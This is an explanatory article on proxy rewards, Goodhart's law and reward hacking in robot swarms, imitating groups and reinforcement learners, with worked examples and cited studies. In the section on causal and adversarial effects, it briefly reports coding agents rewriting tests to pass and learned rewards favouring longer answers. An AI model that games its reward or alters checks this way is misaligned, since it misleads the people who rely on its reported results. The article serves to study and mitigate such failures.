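# Proxy rewards in swarms and other collective optimisers: how a shaped signal stops tracking the true objective

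## Collective optimisers, reward signals and Goodhart's law

A collective optimiser is a group of simple units that search for good solutions together by following local rules, with no central controller while they run. Examples include ant colonies, robot swarms and groups of learning programs. The units rarely have access to their designer's goal for the group. Each one follows a local signal, such as a payment, a score or a scent trail, so the group does well only as long as that signal favours the behaviour the designer wants.

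If a designer wants a swarm of robots to bring good food to a depot but gives one point for every visit to a food site, whatever the food is worth, the robots end up at the nearest site. In *Sophisticated collective foraging with minimalist agents*, Talamali, Bose and colleagues (2019) built a swarm in which ignoring food quality is one setting of a parameter, α. They used up to 200 Kilobots, small robots that move on vibrating motors at about 1 cm per second. A robot that finds a source carries an item home and drops virtual pheromone on the way, a simulated mark that draws other robots along the same path. Every four seconds, it leaves a drop with probability e^(α(Q − Qmax)/Q), where Q is the quality of the item and Qmax is the best quality the robot knows of. For a source half as good as the best, this probability is about 5% at α = 3 and 37% at α = 1. At α = 0 it is 1 for every source,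 so a robot leaves the same trail from a poor source as from a good one.

The signal then no longer reflects quality, and the rule separates sources only by distance. Evaporation halves the strength of a drop about every ten seconds, so a short path, which robots complete more often, keeps a fresher trail. A robot back at the depot may also abandon its source, and is more likely to do so the longer the trip home took. At α = 0, the formula gives a probability of under 1% after a 60-second trip, about 35% after 90 seconds and 100% after 100 seconds.

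Rewarding robots for each visit can favour the wrong food source. Suppose a good source (quality 10) is 1 m from the depot and a poor one (quality 4) is 0.5 m away. If we ignore collisions and searching, a robot moving at 1 cm per second makes 6 round trips to the good source in 20 minutes, or 12 to the poor one. The poor source gets twice as many visits but provides less food weighted for quality (48 against 60). If the near source had quality 6, it would score higher on both measures (72 against 60 for weighted food), and rewarding visits would do no harm.

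Making the pheromone trail depend on source quality can help a swarm favour better sources. In *Quality-Sensitive Foraging by a Robot Swarm through Virtual Pheromone Trails*, Font Llenas, Talamali and colleagues (2018) gave robots the objective of collecting as many objects as possible, weighted by quality, and made the chance of depositing virtual pheromone proportional to quality. They simulated a source of quality 10 at 1 m and a source of quality 5 at distances between 0.5 and 1.5 m. Swarms of 50 always put more robots on the better source, but swarms of 200 had enough spare robots to fill both paths. Both used the same signal, so the way robots divide between sources also depends on swarm size.

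### The groups and what their units see

*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways that units in a group can copy one another's choices. Under "imitation of success", a unit copies the option of another unit, picked at random, with a probability equal to the payoff that other unit received. In the weighted voter model, a simplification of how honeybees choose a nest, each unit advertises its own option at a rate proportional to the quality it measured, then adopts the first option it perceives from a neighbour, without seeing the neighbour's measurement. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo ran a related strategy on 100 Kilobots, which explored the options, measured their quality and signalled their choices to their neighbours.

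Units in an ant algorithm detect marks on the paths ahead, tend to follow the stronger ones and add their own. Real ants lay stronger trails to richer food. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) describes how the trail to the richer of two sources starts out only slightly stronger, attracts a few more foragers, and ends up with nearly all the traffic.

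Particle swarms search a space of numbers. Each particle is a candidate solution that is scored, stores the best point it has visited, and moves towards a mixture of that point and the best one its neighbours have found. Cooperative reinforcement learners each receive observations and a reward, often shared by the whole team, and become more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward.

Robots in an evolved swarm typically do not learn while operating. A program scores whole controllers in trials, keeps the best and varies them, and each robot then acts on its own sensor readings. *On the Minimal Set of Inputs Required for Efficient Neuro-Evolved Foraging* (2019) reports that the most important inputs to one such foraging controller were a sensor for whether the robot is holding an item and the light that marks the nest. Neither input measures how much the swarm has collected. In teams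 of AI agents, the units are programs built on language models. Each receives its instructions, the other agents' messages and files, and the results of any automatic checks, and produces the next piece of work.

### Terms and notation

The true objective, G, is what the designer wants the whole group to achieve, written as a score of the group's joint behaviour. Each unit receives a signal, r. A proxy is a measurable signal used in place of G. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a similar problem, in which a regulator has a goal G but does not know enough to act on it directly and can act only on a measurable quantity. A shaped reward is one that a designer has added to the true reward, or put in its place, to make learning easier. Reward hacking is scoring high on the proxy in a way that fails to achieve G.

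A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A population share is the fraction of a group that currently holds an option. Soma and colleagues point out that for an imitating group these amount to the same thing: picking a unit at random from a group with 70% of its members at site A is just like drawing an action from a policy that chooses A with probability 0.7. In a very large group under imitation of success, the share x of an option changes at the rate

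x · (r − r̄),

where r is the average payoff of the units holding that option and r̄ is the average over the whole group. This is the replicator equation. Options that pay above average spread and the others shrink. Soma and colleagues show that a single learner following an old reinforcement learning rule, Cross Learning, changes its action probabilities by the same amount on average. A badly chosen reward can therefore mislead an imitating group much as it misleads one learner. G appears nowhere in the equation, and it influences the group only so far as r carries information about it.

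Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours options that score high on the signal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) quantify it in two ways in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(value/τ), and the pressure is e^(−τ), which approaches 1 as τ approaches 0. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one 62% of the time at τ = 1 (pressure 0.37) and more than 99% of the time at τ = 0.1 (pressure 0.90). If the values come from a faulty proxy, low pressure limits the damage by spreading the agent's choices over both actions, while high pressure concentrates them on the action the proxy scores higher.

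A Nash equilibrium is a joint behaviour in which no unit can gain by changing only its own behaviour. It matters when units receive separate rewards and get in each other's way, as robots do on a crowded path. In the earlier example with two food sources, suppose two robots each earn a point per visit, and collisions cut visits to the near source from 12 for a lone robot to 7 each for a pair. Both robots go to the near source, and neither gains by leaving, because it would make only 6 visits to the far one. Together they deliver 14 items of quality 4, so G is 56. With one robot at each source, G would be 108.

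### Why designers replace the true objective

The most basic reason to use a proxy is that designers often cannot write G down. Karwowski and colleagues say that real tasks are usually too complex for a reward function to capture in full, and that it is often better to treat the reward as a proxy from the start. But a designer who can state G exactly, as Font Llenas and colleagues could, still has reasons to reward the units for something else.

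The true objective, G, may be measurable only after the group has had to decide. A bee colony learns how good a nest is by living in it, but its scouts have to choose one after a brief inspection. Software that a team of agents writes today may fail in use months from now.

Measurement can also take too long. Font Llenas and colleagues averaged 100 simulated runs per condition, but ran four demonstrations with physical Kilobots, each lasting half an hour or more. The simulator was a surrogate, a fast approximate model used to score candidates in place of the real evaluation. It overstated the swarm's performance, as the simulated robots moved faster than the real ones, had no motor noise and brought back more objects.

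G is often defined only for the group as a whole. The robots in that study could not perceive one another, so none of them could know the swarm's total. Broadcasting the total would not help much, because in a swarm of 100 a robot's own deliveries make up around 1% of it, and fluctuations in the other 99 robots' deliveries easily hide the effect of any change in its behaviour.

A reward can also be too sparse to learn from. If a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row between two options, a learner choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2^20 is 1,048,576). Every other attempt returns zero, which gives the learner nothing to improve on. A small reward for each correct step makes the task easy, which is the main appeal of shaped rewards.

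### Goodhart's law

Central banks had similar reasons for using a proxy when the best-known warning about the practice, Goodhart's law, appeared. In the early 1970s many of them adopted targets for the quantity of money as a manageable stand-in for their final aim of controlling inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and volatile interest rates of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships somewhat anyway, but he found it remarkable that the measures chosen as targets seemed to fare worst.

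Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. It holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it in order to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observations. The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) deals with the auditing of British universities and draws on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's law, on how social indicators become corrupt once people base decisions on them, arguably came before Goodhart's.

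The short form of Goodhart's law brings to mind people who game a target, and much of the economics is about them. In Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, a statistician fits a prediction rule to honest data and publishes it, after which the people it scores pay to alter the inputs. The 1975 wording is the better guide to swarms because it applies even when nobody is gaming the target. While robots visit the two food sources equally often, a visit brings in 7 points of quality on average, and the number of visits is a fair measure of the food collected. Once trails reinforce visits, the robots crowd onto the near source and a visit brings in only 4 points, so the regularity collapses under pressure even though no robot has cheated.

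It is a tendency, though, and how often it happens has to be measured. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward ended below its earlier peak in 19.3% of their simulated experiments.

### Constants, correlates and bonuses

Designers use three kinds of reward signal in place of G alone, and each retains a different amount of information about G. The first is a constant reward, which cannot rank options by itself. The second is a proxy correlated with G, which ranks options correctly over some range. The third keeps G and adds a bonus F, so that r = G + F. The example of the two food sources illustrates all three. Its proxy is a quality sensor that is exact for items of quality up to 7 but cannot read higher.

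| Payment per visit | Good source, 6 visits | Poor source, 12 visits | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 60 | 48 | Good |
| Constant of 1 | 6 | 12 | Poor |
| Sensor reading, at most 7 | 42 | 48 | Poor |
| True quality plus 1 | 66 | 60 | Good |
| True quality plus 3 | 78 | 84 | Poor |

The constant bonus is the same for every visit, so options with shorter travel times earn more of it per minute, and this difference decides the outcome. If all options took equally long, the bonus would favour none of them, and chance would have more influence on the group's choice. The sensor fails only because the quality of one source is beyond its range; with qualities of 7 and 3, it would rank the two correctly. A small bonus is harmless, but the ranking flips once the bonus passes 2 points per visit. That threshold depends on the distances and qualities of the sources, which the designer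 may not know in advance.

All of these totals assume that each robot goes where its own total is highest. In real groups, members copy neighbours, follow trails, learn from a few noisy samples or compete for payment, and the same signal can have different effects in different groups, as it did in the swarms of 50 and 200 robots. The question is therefore which properties of the signal and of the group's rule for updating its behaviour determine whether G still rises.

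## Why an imperfect measure fails under strong selection

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four effects, according to why the proxy stops tracking the goal. In the simplest, the regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also tends to choose favourable noise. If 100 robots each rate a different nest site with an unreliable sensor and the swarm moves to the top-rated site, that site is probably good but rated too highly.

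The extremal effect occurs when selection pushes a group into conditions where the measure no longer tracks the objective as it did before. More traffic on a path means more food as long as robots have room to pass each other, so a program that keeps selecting controllers for traffic ends up with jams. Sometimes this happens because the designer fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases. At other times the relationship changes at a threshold, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, or the food sensor that could not read above 7.

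The causal effect arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Thick pheromone trails normally lead to good food, because successful robots laid them. If the designer reprograms every robot to lay twice as much pheromone per trip, the trails get thicker but no more food arrives. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a similar example for chatbots in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward may come to favour length, and selecting for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

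The adversarial effect needs a second agent with a goal of its own. Robots that learn from a reward for each delivery might discover that they can take an item out of the depot and deliver it again. A Kilobot with fixed rules cannot find this trick. Gao and colleagues thought that the language models they tested in 2022 were also too weak to manipulate their reward, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists test rewriting among the known exploits of coding agents.

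Regressional and extremal effects require nothing except selection, so every collective optimiser is exposed to them. Selection here includes the evolution of robot controllers.

### The best of N noisy finds

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measured score, G the true value and ξ the error. Suppose N robots each find one site and the swarm adopts the site with the highest M. True values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

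The variances of G and ξ add, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, rising to 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying these values by 1.41 gives the winner's expected proxy score. G and ξ contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average half of any high score is true value and half is luck.

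| Finds compared (N) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Best true value on offer | Winner's true value if 1% of readings are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 1.97 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

When errors are normally distributed, larger swarms still choose better sites, but they overestimate those sites more. The gap between the chosen site's score and its true value grows from 1.09 at N = 10 to 2.29 at N = 1,000. The chosen site also falls further short of the best one available, by 0.45 in the small swarm and 0.95 in the large one.

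El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options falls towards zero in this case, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the effect benign because G keeps growing anyway. They also allow the error to depend on G. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, options that score above a high threshold m have an expected true value of about

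m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the factor of one half in the example. The term a + c is the covariance between M and G, so when all the variables are normally distributed, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with G remains worth following however hard the group selects.

The 2019 overview *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it, and contrasts it with the extremal form, which is harder to anticipate. In the example, halving every score corrects the overestimate of the winner's value, but the same site still wins. Taking more readings per site can change the winner. Averaging four readings cuts the error variance to a quarter, so a swarm that can take 1,000 readings does better to measure 250 sites four times each (expected true value of the chosen site 2.52) than 1,000 sites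 once (2.29). With only 100 readings, the two approaches are almost equal.

### When the error has heavier tails

The last column of the table shows what happens if very large errors are more common than very large true values. One reading in a hundred is faulty and returns a random number between 10 and 10,000. A site with a faulty reading beats every site without one, and since faults are equally likely at good and bad sites, the winner is then worth 0 on average. The chance that no robot gets a faulty reading is 78% in a swarm of 25, 37% in a swarm of 100, and almost zero in a swarm of 1,000. The true value of the chosen site therefore peaks at around 25 robots, and the largest swarm does no better than a random choice.

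El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall with a smoother error. In their model, G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, so large errors become rarer only slowly. In one of their simulations, the chance of an error above x is proportional to x^(−2.5). To score above 10, a site with G = 1 needs an error above 9 and a site with G = 0 needs one above 10, so the site with G = 1 is 1.30 times as likely to do so. For a threshold of 100, it is only 1.03 times as likely. Selecting for extreme scores therefore barely favours high G, and the expected true value falls back to 0.5, the same as for a random pick.

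For this kind of error, their results suggest that keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between M and G. At ρ = 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the shape of the tails matters more than the correlation. With exponential errors, which have thinner tails, G levels off instead of falling. If G has the heavier tail, the highest scores predict G very well.

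The failure is worse still if the proxy's largest errors occur at the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G. They also simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows. The proxy underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true score across candidate settings. Of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They treat this toy model only as a hint that feedback between a system and its users could produce heavy-tailed errors.

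A simple defence against faulty readings is to take two per site and use the lower one. If faults are independent, both readings of a site are faulty one time in 10,000, which reduces the chance that a swarm of 1,000 is misled from near certainty to about 10%. The second reading doesn't help if the site itself causes the fault, for example with a shiny surface that dazzles every robot's sensor.

### Why the two rewards rise together and then part

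Karwowski and colleagues explain, without assuming measurement noise, why the true reward rises and then falls in reinforcement learning. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The achievable frequencies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies with no randomness.

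If training always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest, it can go straight while it is inside the solid. The true reward rises too if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The proxy still rises, but the true reward may start to fall. Each further face forces another turn, which may also lower the true reward.

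For example, a robot might divide its time between site A, site B and standing idle. The true reward per hour is 1 at A, 2 at B and 0 when idle, while the proxy reward is 3, 2 and 0. The robot starts by spending a third of its time on each, which gives an average true reward of 1 and an average proxy reward of 1.67. Training moves idle time to both sites, but faster to A, until the robot spends 60% of its time at A and 40% at B. The true reward is now 1.4 and the proxy reward 2.6. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if the robot moves time from B to A. The robot ends up spending all its time at A, where the proxy reward is 3 and the true reward is back to 1.

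Karwowski and colleagues found drops in 19.3% of cases, using 30,400 data points from small simulated worlds (grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states). They made their proxies by blending the true reward with a second, random one, so the 19.3% figure does not measure how often proxies written by people fail. Drops were less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small. Robot experiments have produced a similar curve when designers tuned controllers in a simulator and then ran them on real robots.

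Their remedy is to stop training early. The designer supplies θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector, measured within the space of achievable frequencies. In the example, that length is 2.16, and setting θ to the true angle of 49° gives a threshold of 1.63. The proxy gains 2.16 per unit on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so training stops at the turn, where the true reward peaks.

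If θ is correct, the rule guarantees that no true reward within that angle declines during training, and it prevented every drop in the experiments. However, it also stops runs that would have continued to improve, and so gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Had the proxy in the example been exactly right, stopping would have lost 13% of the reward (2.6 instead of 3). If an overconfident designer sets θ to 15°, the threshold drops to 0.56 and the robot continues to the bad end.

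Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This is compatible with the stopping rule, which can find a safe point only because someone has already bounded the proxy's error. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from occasional, expensive measurements of the true reward. That seems realistic for a foraging swarm, where someone can count the deliveries, but much less so for a goal nobody can write down.

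### What counts as a safe proxy

A designer could instead look for a proxy that is safe under any amount of selection pressure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom with 1 each and the kitchen with nothing is unhackable, because whenever one set of rooms earns more reward than another, its true value is at least as high. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which together have twice the true value.

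This robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxy qualifies once policies can involve chance. The proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards must give every policy the same total. A policy's total reward is linear in how often it takes each action, so if two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

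A swarm that splits between options runs into the same problem. Suppose three sites are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. A swarm with all its robots at the middle site has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2. If it divides evenly between the best and worst sites, its proxy score and true value are both 1.5. The split raises the proxy score but lowers the true value, even though the proxy ranks the sites correctly.

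The definition is deliberately cautious, as it considers only whether a harmful switch exists and ignores whether any optimiser would make it. With the three sites, a swarm that maximised the proxy would end up at the best site and do no harm. At the other extreme, a reward with the same total for every policy is unhackable and gives no guidance at all. (A constant payment per visit is a different thing, since the number of visits depends on what the robot does.)

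*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more loosely, relative to a base policy such as people's normal behaviour. A proxy must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy would. For instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave roughly like human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

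Laidlaw and colleagues found proxies in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and chatbot training that passed the correlation test and still led to hacking. They reduced the hacking by penalising policies for their χ² divergence from the base policy, which grows quickly when a policy relies on behaviour that is rare in the base policy. If a policy does something half the time that the base policy does 1% of the time, the χ² divergence is about 24, against 1.6 for the more usual KL divergence. Their comparison covers the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses.

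Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation r. They prove that the improvement in true reward over the base policy is at least

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²),

where P is the gain in proxy reward and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. With r = 0.9 and P = 1, a χ² divergence of 2 guarantees an improvement of 0.46, while at a divergence of 6 the guarantee has gone. In their experiments the method had better worst-case results than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. The guarantee holds only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. It therefore leaves out genuinely new behaviour, which is often what a designer hopes a search will find.

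### Very capable optimisers and constrained ones

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the limit of optimisation pressure, where an agent knows its environment completely and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They compare this agent with a policy that knows nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and does little harm. They define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold that is no higher than what such a policy achieves.

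They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires a proxy with at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. D is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer, and p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome. For a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes. The proxy would have to cover millions or billions of alternatives because the agent can seldom reach any particular outcome.

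The proof assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. It also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach. A second version lets blocks of outcomes share a reward, but learning about one block still reveals nothing about another. The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. In Marklund and colleagues' simplified model, suppose one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, p is one in a million and the threshold is 0.5. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. For a swarm that can reach any of three food sites, the bound is a few bits at most.

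Their companion result, Goldilocks' Law, is that limiting the agent can make even a poor proxy useful. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best policies available without any knowledge. However little information the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than those policies. The proof assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they meet the true objective. It does not show how to find the right level of pressure, or that every proxy has one. The two results are consistent because the first allows unlimited optimisation of the proxy and the second limits it.

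### How group size adds to the pressure

Karwowski, Skalse, Laidlaw, Liu, Marklund and their colleagues all study a single optimiser. The M = G + ξ model describes selection from a pool of options, and the result is the same whether one searcher or a thousand filled the pool. So if N units search in parallel and all copy the best-scoring find, the number of independent finds measures optimisation pressure.

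We can express this in the same units as the penalties. Compared with adopting a random find, adopting the best of N has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N and a χ² divergence of N²/(2N − 1) − 1. For N = 10, 100 and 1,000, the KL divergence is 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9, and the χ² divergence is 4.3, 49 and 499. With these values and normally distributed proxy scores, the bound from Liu and colleagues guarantees that adopting the best find beats adopting a random one once the correlation reaches about 0.67 for 10 finds, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. A proxy that gives this guarantee in a small swarm may therefore not give it in a large one. The large swarm would still do well if the errors were normally distributed, but the designer would need to know that they were.

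Finds strengthen selection only if they are independent. A thousand robots that all visit the same three sites have only three options to choose from, though they have many readings of each. Repeated rounds add more finds, so 20 robots that search and copy 50 times can compare up to 1,000. If each round starts near the last winner, the group also moves further from the conditions in which the designer checked the proxy, which makes the extremal effect more likely.

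Parallel search also makes rare flaws easier to find. Suppose one search in 1,000 turns up a behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without serving the true objective. If each searcher makes one attempt, a group of 100 has about a 10% chance of finding it, and a group of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. If everyone copies the top scorer, a single discovery can spread the behaviour through the whole group.

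The geometric account applies less directly, because it assumes small steps uphill, whereas a group that copies its best member makes large jumps. It fits better when a large group imitates gradually, since the group then changes, on average, like a single learner. Early stopping is harder to apply to a swarm, because there is no central controller to monitor the proxy and stop the process. The designer has to limit optimisation through the local rules instead, for example by restricting how many finds a robot compares before it commits to one.

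Designers can also let robots copy a choice without its score, as in the weighted voter model. If each robot then takes its own measurement of the new site, one faulty reading can draw a few robots there, but they will advertise the site according to their own readings. A site that every sensor overrates will keep attracting robots.

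## What a swarm does when every option pays the same

In the weighted voter model, robots copy a neighbour's choice without seeing that option's score, so quality can influence the group only through how much each robot advertises its choice. If every option has the same score, quality no longer influences the outcome, which then depends on other features of the group.

### How copying adds up to learning

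*Self-Organized Collective Decision Making* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2014) introduced the model for a swarm choosing between two sites on either side of a nest. Each robot visits the site it currently favours, measures its quality and returns to the nest. There it advertises the site for a random time, whose average length is proportional to the measured quality. It then adopts the site of a randomly chosen advertising robot nearby and goes to inspect it. No robot compares the two sites' qualities, but supporters of the better site advertise for longer, so at any moment they make up more of the robots that others can copy.

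The rule imitates honeybees looking for a nest, whose scouts dance for longer when they have found a better site. Soma and colleagues simplify it to rounds, in which every bee measures, advertises and then copies. Let x be the share of bees at site A, r the average quality they measure and r̄ the average over the whole swarm of N bees. A bee that measured quality r does a fraction r/(N·r̄) of all the advertising, so it attracts that fraction of the bees at every other site. The N·x bees at A together attract x·(r/r̄)·(1 − x) of the swarm from elsewhere. Bees at the other sites attract supporters away from A in the same way. Subtracting these losses gives the change in A's share per round:

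x · (r − r̄)/r̄.

This is the replicator equation divided by the average payoff. If 100 bees start evenly divided between a site of quality 0.9 and one of quality 0.6, the average is 0.75. Each bee at the better site raises that site's share by 0.6 percentage points, and each bee at the worse site lowers it by 0.4. The better site's share therefore gains 30 points and loses 20, rising from 50% to 60%.

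A single reinforcement learner could make the same changes. It would try a site, receive a reward r, and shift its probabilities towards that site by a step proportional to r/r̄. Soma and colleagues call this rule Maynard-Cross Learning and prove that a very large swarm of weighted voters changes exactly as this learner does on average. Each bee acts as one of the learner's trials, and the swarm runs all the trials in parallel. The bees themselves do not learn anything from their rewards, since they copy whichever site they see advertised first. (Real scouts also commit to sites spontaneously and send stop signals to one another, which the model leaves out.)

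Imitation of success follows the undivided equation, x · (r − r̄). Its payoffs are copying probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1, and r̄ is at most 1. Weighted voters, whose equation divides by r̄, therefore change at least as fast as imitators in a large group, and much faster when all payoffs are low.

### How many bees the equation needs

The proof assumes an infinite swarm, so Soma and colleagues simulated finite ones to see how far it holds. Each swarm chose among 10 sites, with qualities spread between 0 and 1 and noisy measurements, and they ran each swarm size with 1,000 random seeds. Every run ended in unanimity, but small swarms often agreed on the wrong site. About 500 scouts were enough to follow the equation closely and find the best site. Real swarms of 10,000 bees use roughly 200 to 500 scouts, but Soma and colleagues chose their settings arbitrarily and advise against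 reading much into the exact number.

Each bee needs to see only a few others, since neighbourhoods of five gave nearly the predicted behaviour. With a neighbourhood of one, a bee copies its only neighbour however briefly that neighbour advertises, so quality has no effect on the choice even though the bees still measure it correctly.

### Drift decides between equal rewards

If we replace every quality with the same constant, r equals r̄ and the expected change is zero, but the shares in a finite swarm still vary at random. When 100 robots choose independently between two equally advertised sites, the share at each site typically changes by about 5 percentage points in a round. Nothing pulls the shares back, so these changes accumulate until one site has lost all its supporters and, under pure copying, cannot regain any.

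Each site's chance of winning equals its starting share of the robots, because the expected change in that share is zero. If 70 of 100 robots start at site A, A's expected share stays at 70%. Its final share is either 100% or 0%, so A must win 70% of the time. Valentini and colleagues found this straight-line relationship in 25,000 simulated runs of a swarm of 100. A standard approximation for drift puts the average time to unanimity from an even start at about 1.4 rounds per robot, or 139 rounds for 100 robots. An observer would see the swarm deliberate and reach a unanimous decision, but that decision gives no information about the true objective, G.

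Drift also matters when qualities differ slightly. In the same simulations, with sites of quality 1 and 0.875, swarms of 10 chose the better site with a probability only slightly above the share of robots that favoured it at the start. Swarms of 500 almost always chose it unless that share was very small. Measurement errors, by contrast, did not change accuracy at standard deviations of up to 0.2, even for sites of quality 1 and 0.969, because the errors of many robots average out.

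Real swarms rarely copy all the time. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) let robots sometimes ignore their neighbours and adopt whichever option they find themselves. When both options give the same reward, copying has no average effect, so these independent discoveries decide the outcome. Let x be option A's share of the swarm, d the chance that a discovery favours A, and η the fraction of updates that come from discovery. On average, x changes by η · (d − x), so it moves towards d. The swarm therefore ends up, on average, divided in proportion to how easily robots find each option, however small η is.

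A bias in how often robots find each option can also cancel a real difference in quality. Zakir and colleagues gave the worse option 92% of the better one's quality and made 5% of updates independent. When robots found the worse option about three times as often as the better one, the swarm stayed evenly divided.

Cross-inhibition, another rule modelled on honeybees, can break such deadlocks. A robot that receives a conflicting opinion becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt the opinions they receive. Encounters between robots with opposing opinions make equal numbers on both sides undecided, but the larger side then recruits more of them, so a small lead grows. In simulations and 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots, this produced clear majorities where the weighted voter model stalled. The drawback is that an early lead for the worse option can grow too, but this doesn't matter when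 the options are equally good and the designer only needs the swarm to agree. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) shows that without cross-inhibition, four robots that never change their opinion, two for each option, are enough to destabilise agreement among 96 others that use the voter model.

### Adding a constant to unequal rewards

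A designer might add a constant to rewards that do differ, to keep them all positive or to encourage robots to take part. The ranking of the options stays the same, but the swarm converges more slowly because the weighted voter model responds to the ratio of rewards. In the earlier example, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better site by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Starting from equal shares, the better site passes 99% in 12 rounds. If we add 10 to both rewards, each round multiplies the odds by only 10.9/10.6, about 1.028, and reaching 99% takes 165 rounds.

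The same constant cancels out of the equation for imitation of success, because it raises r and r̄ equally:

(r + 10) − (r̄ + 10) = r − r̄.

But a unit cannot copy another with a probability of 10.9. If qualities lie between 0 and 1, the new rewards lie between 10 and 11, and dividing them by 11 makes them valid probabilities. This also divides the difference between the sites by 11, so the constant does slow the group.

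| Rewards at the two sites | Rounds to 99%, weighted voters | Rounds to 99%, imitation of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 12 | 14 |
| Both halved | 12 | 29 |
| 10 added to both | 165 | Not valid probabilities |
| 10 added, then divided by 11 | 165 | 167 |

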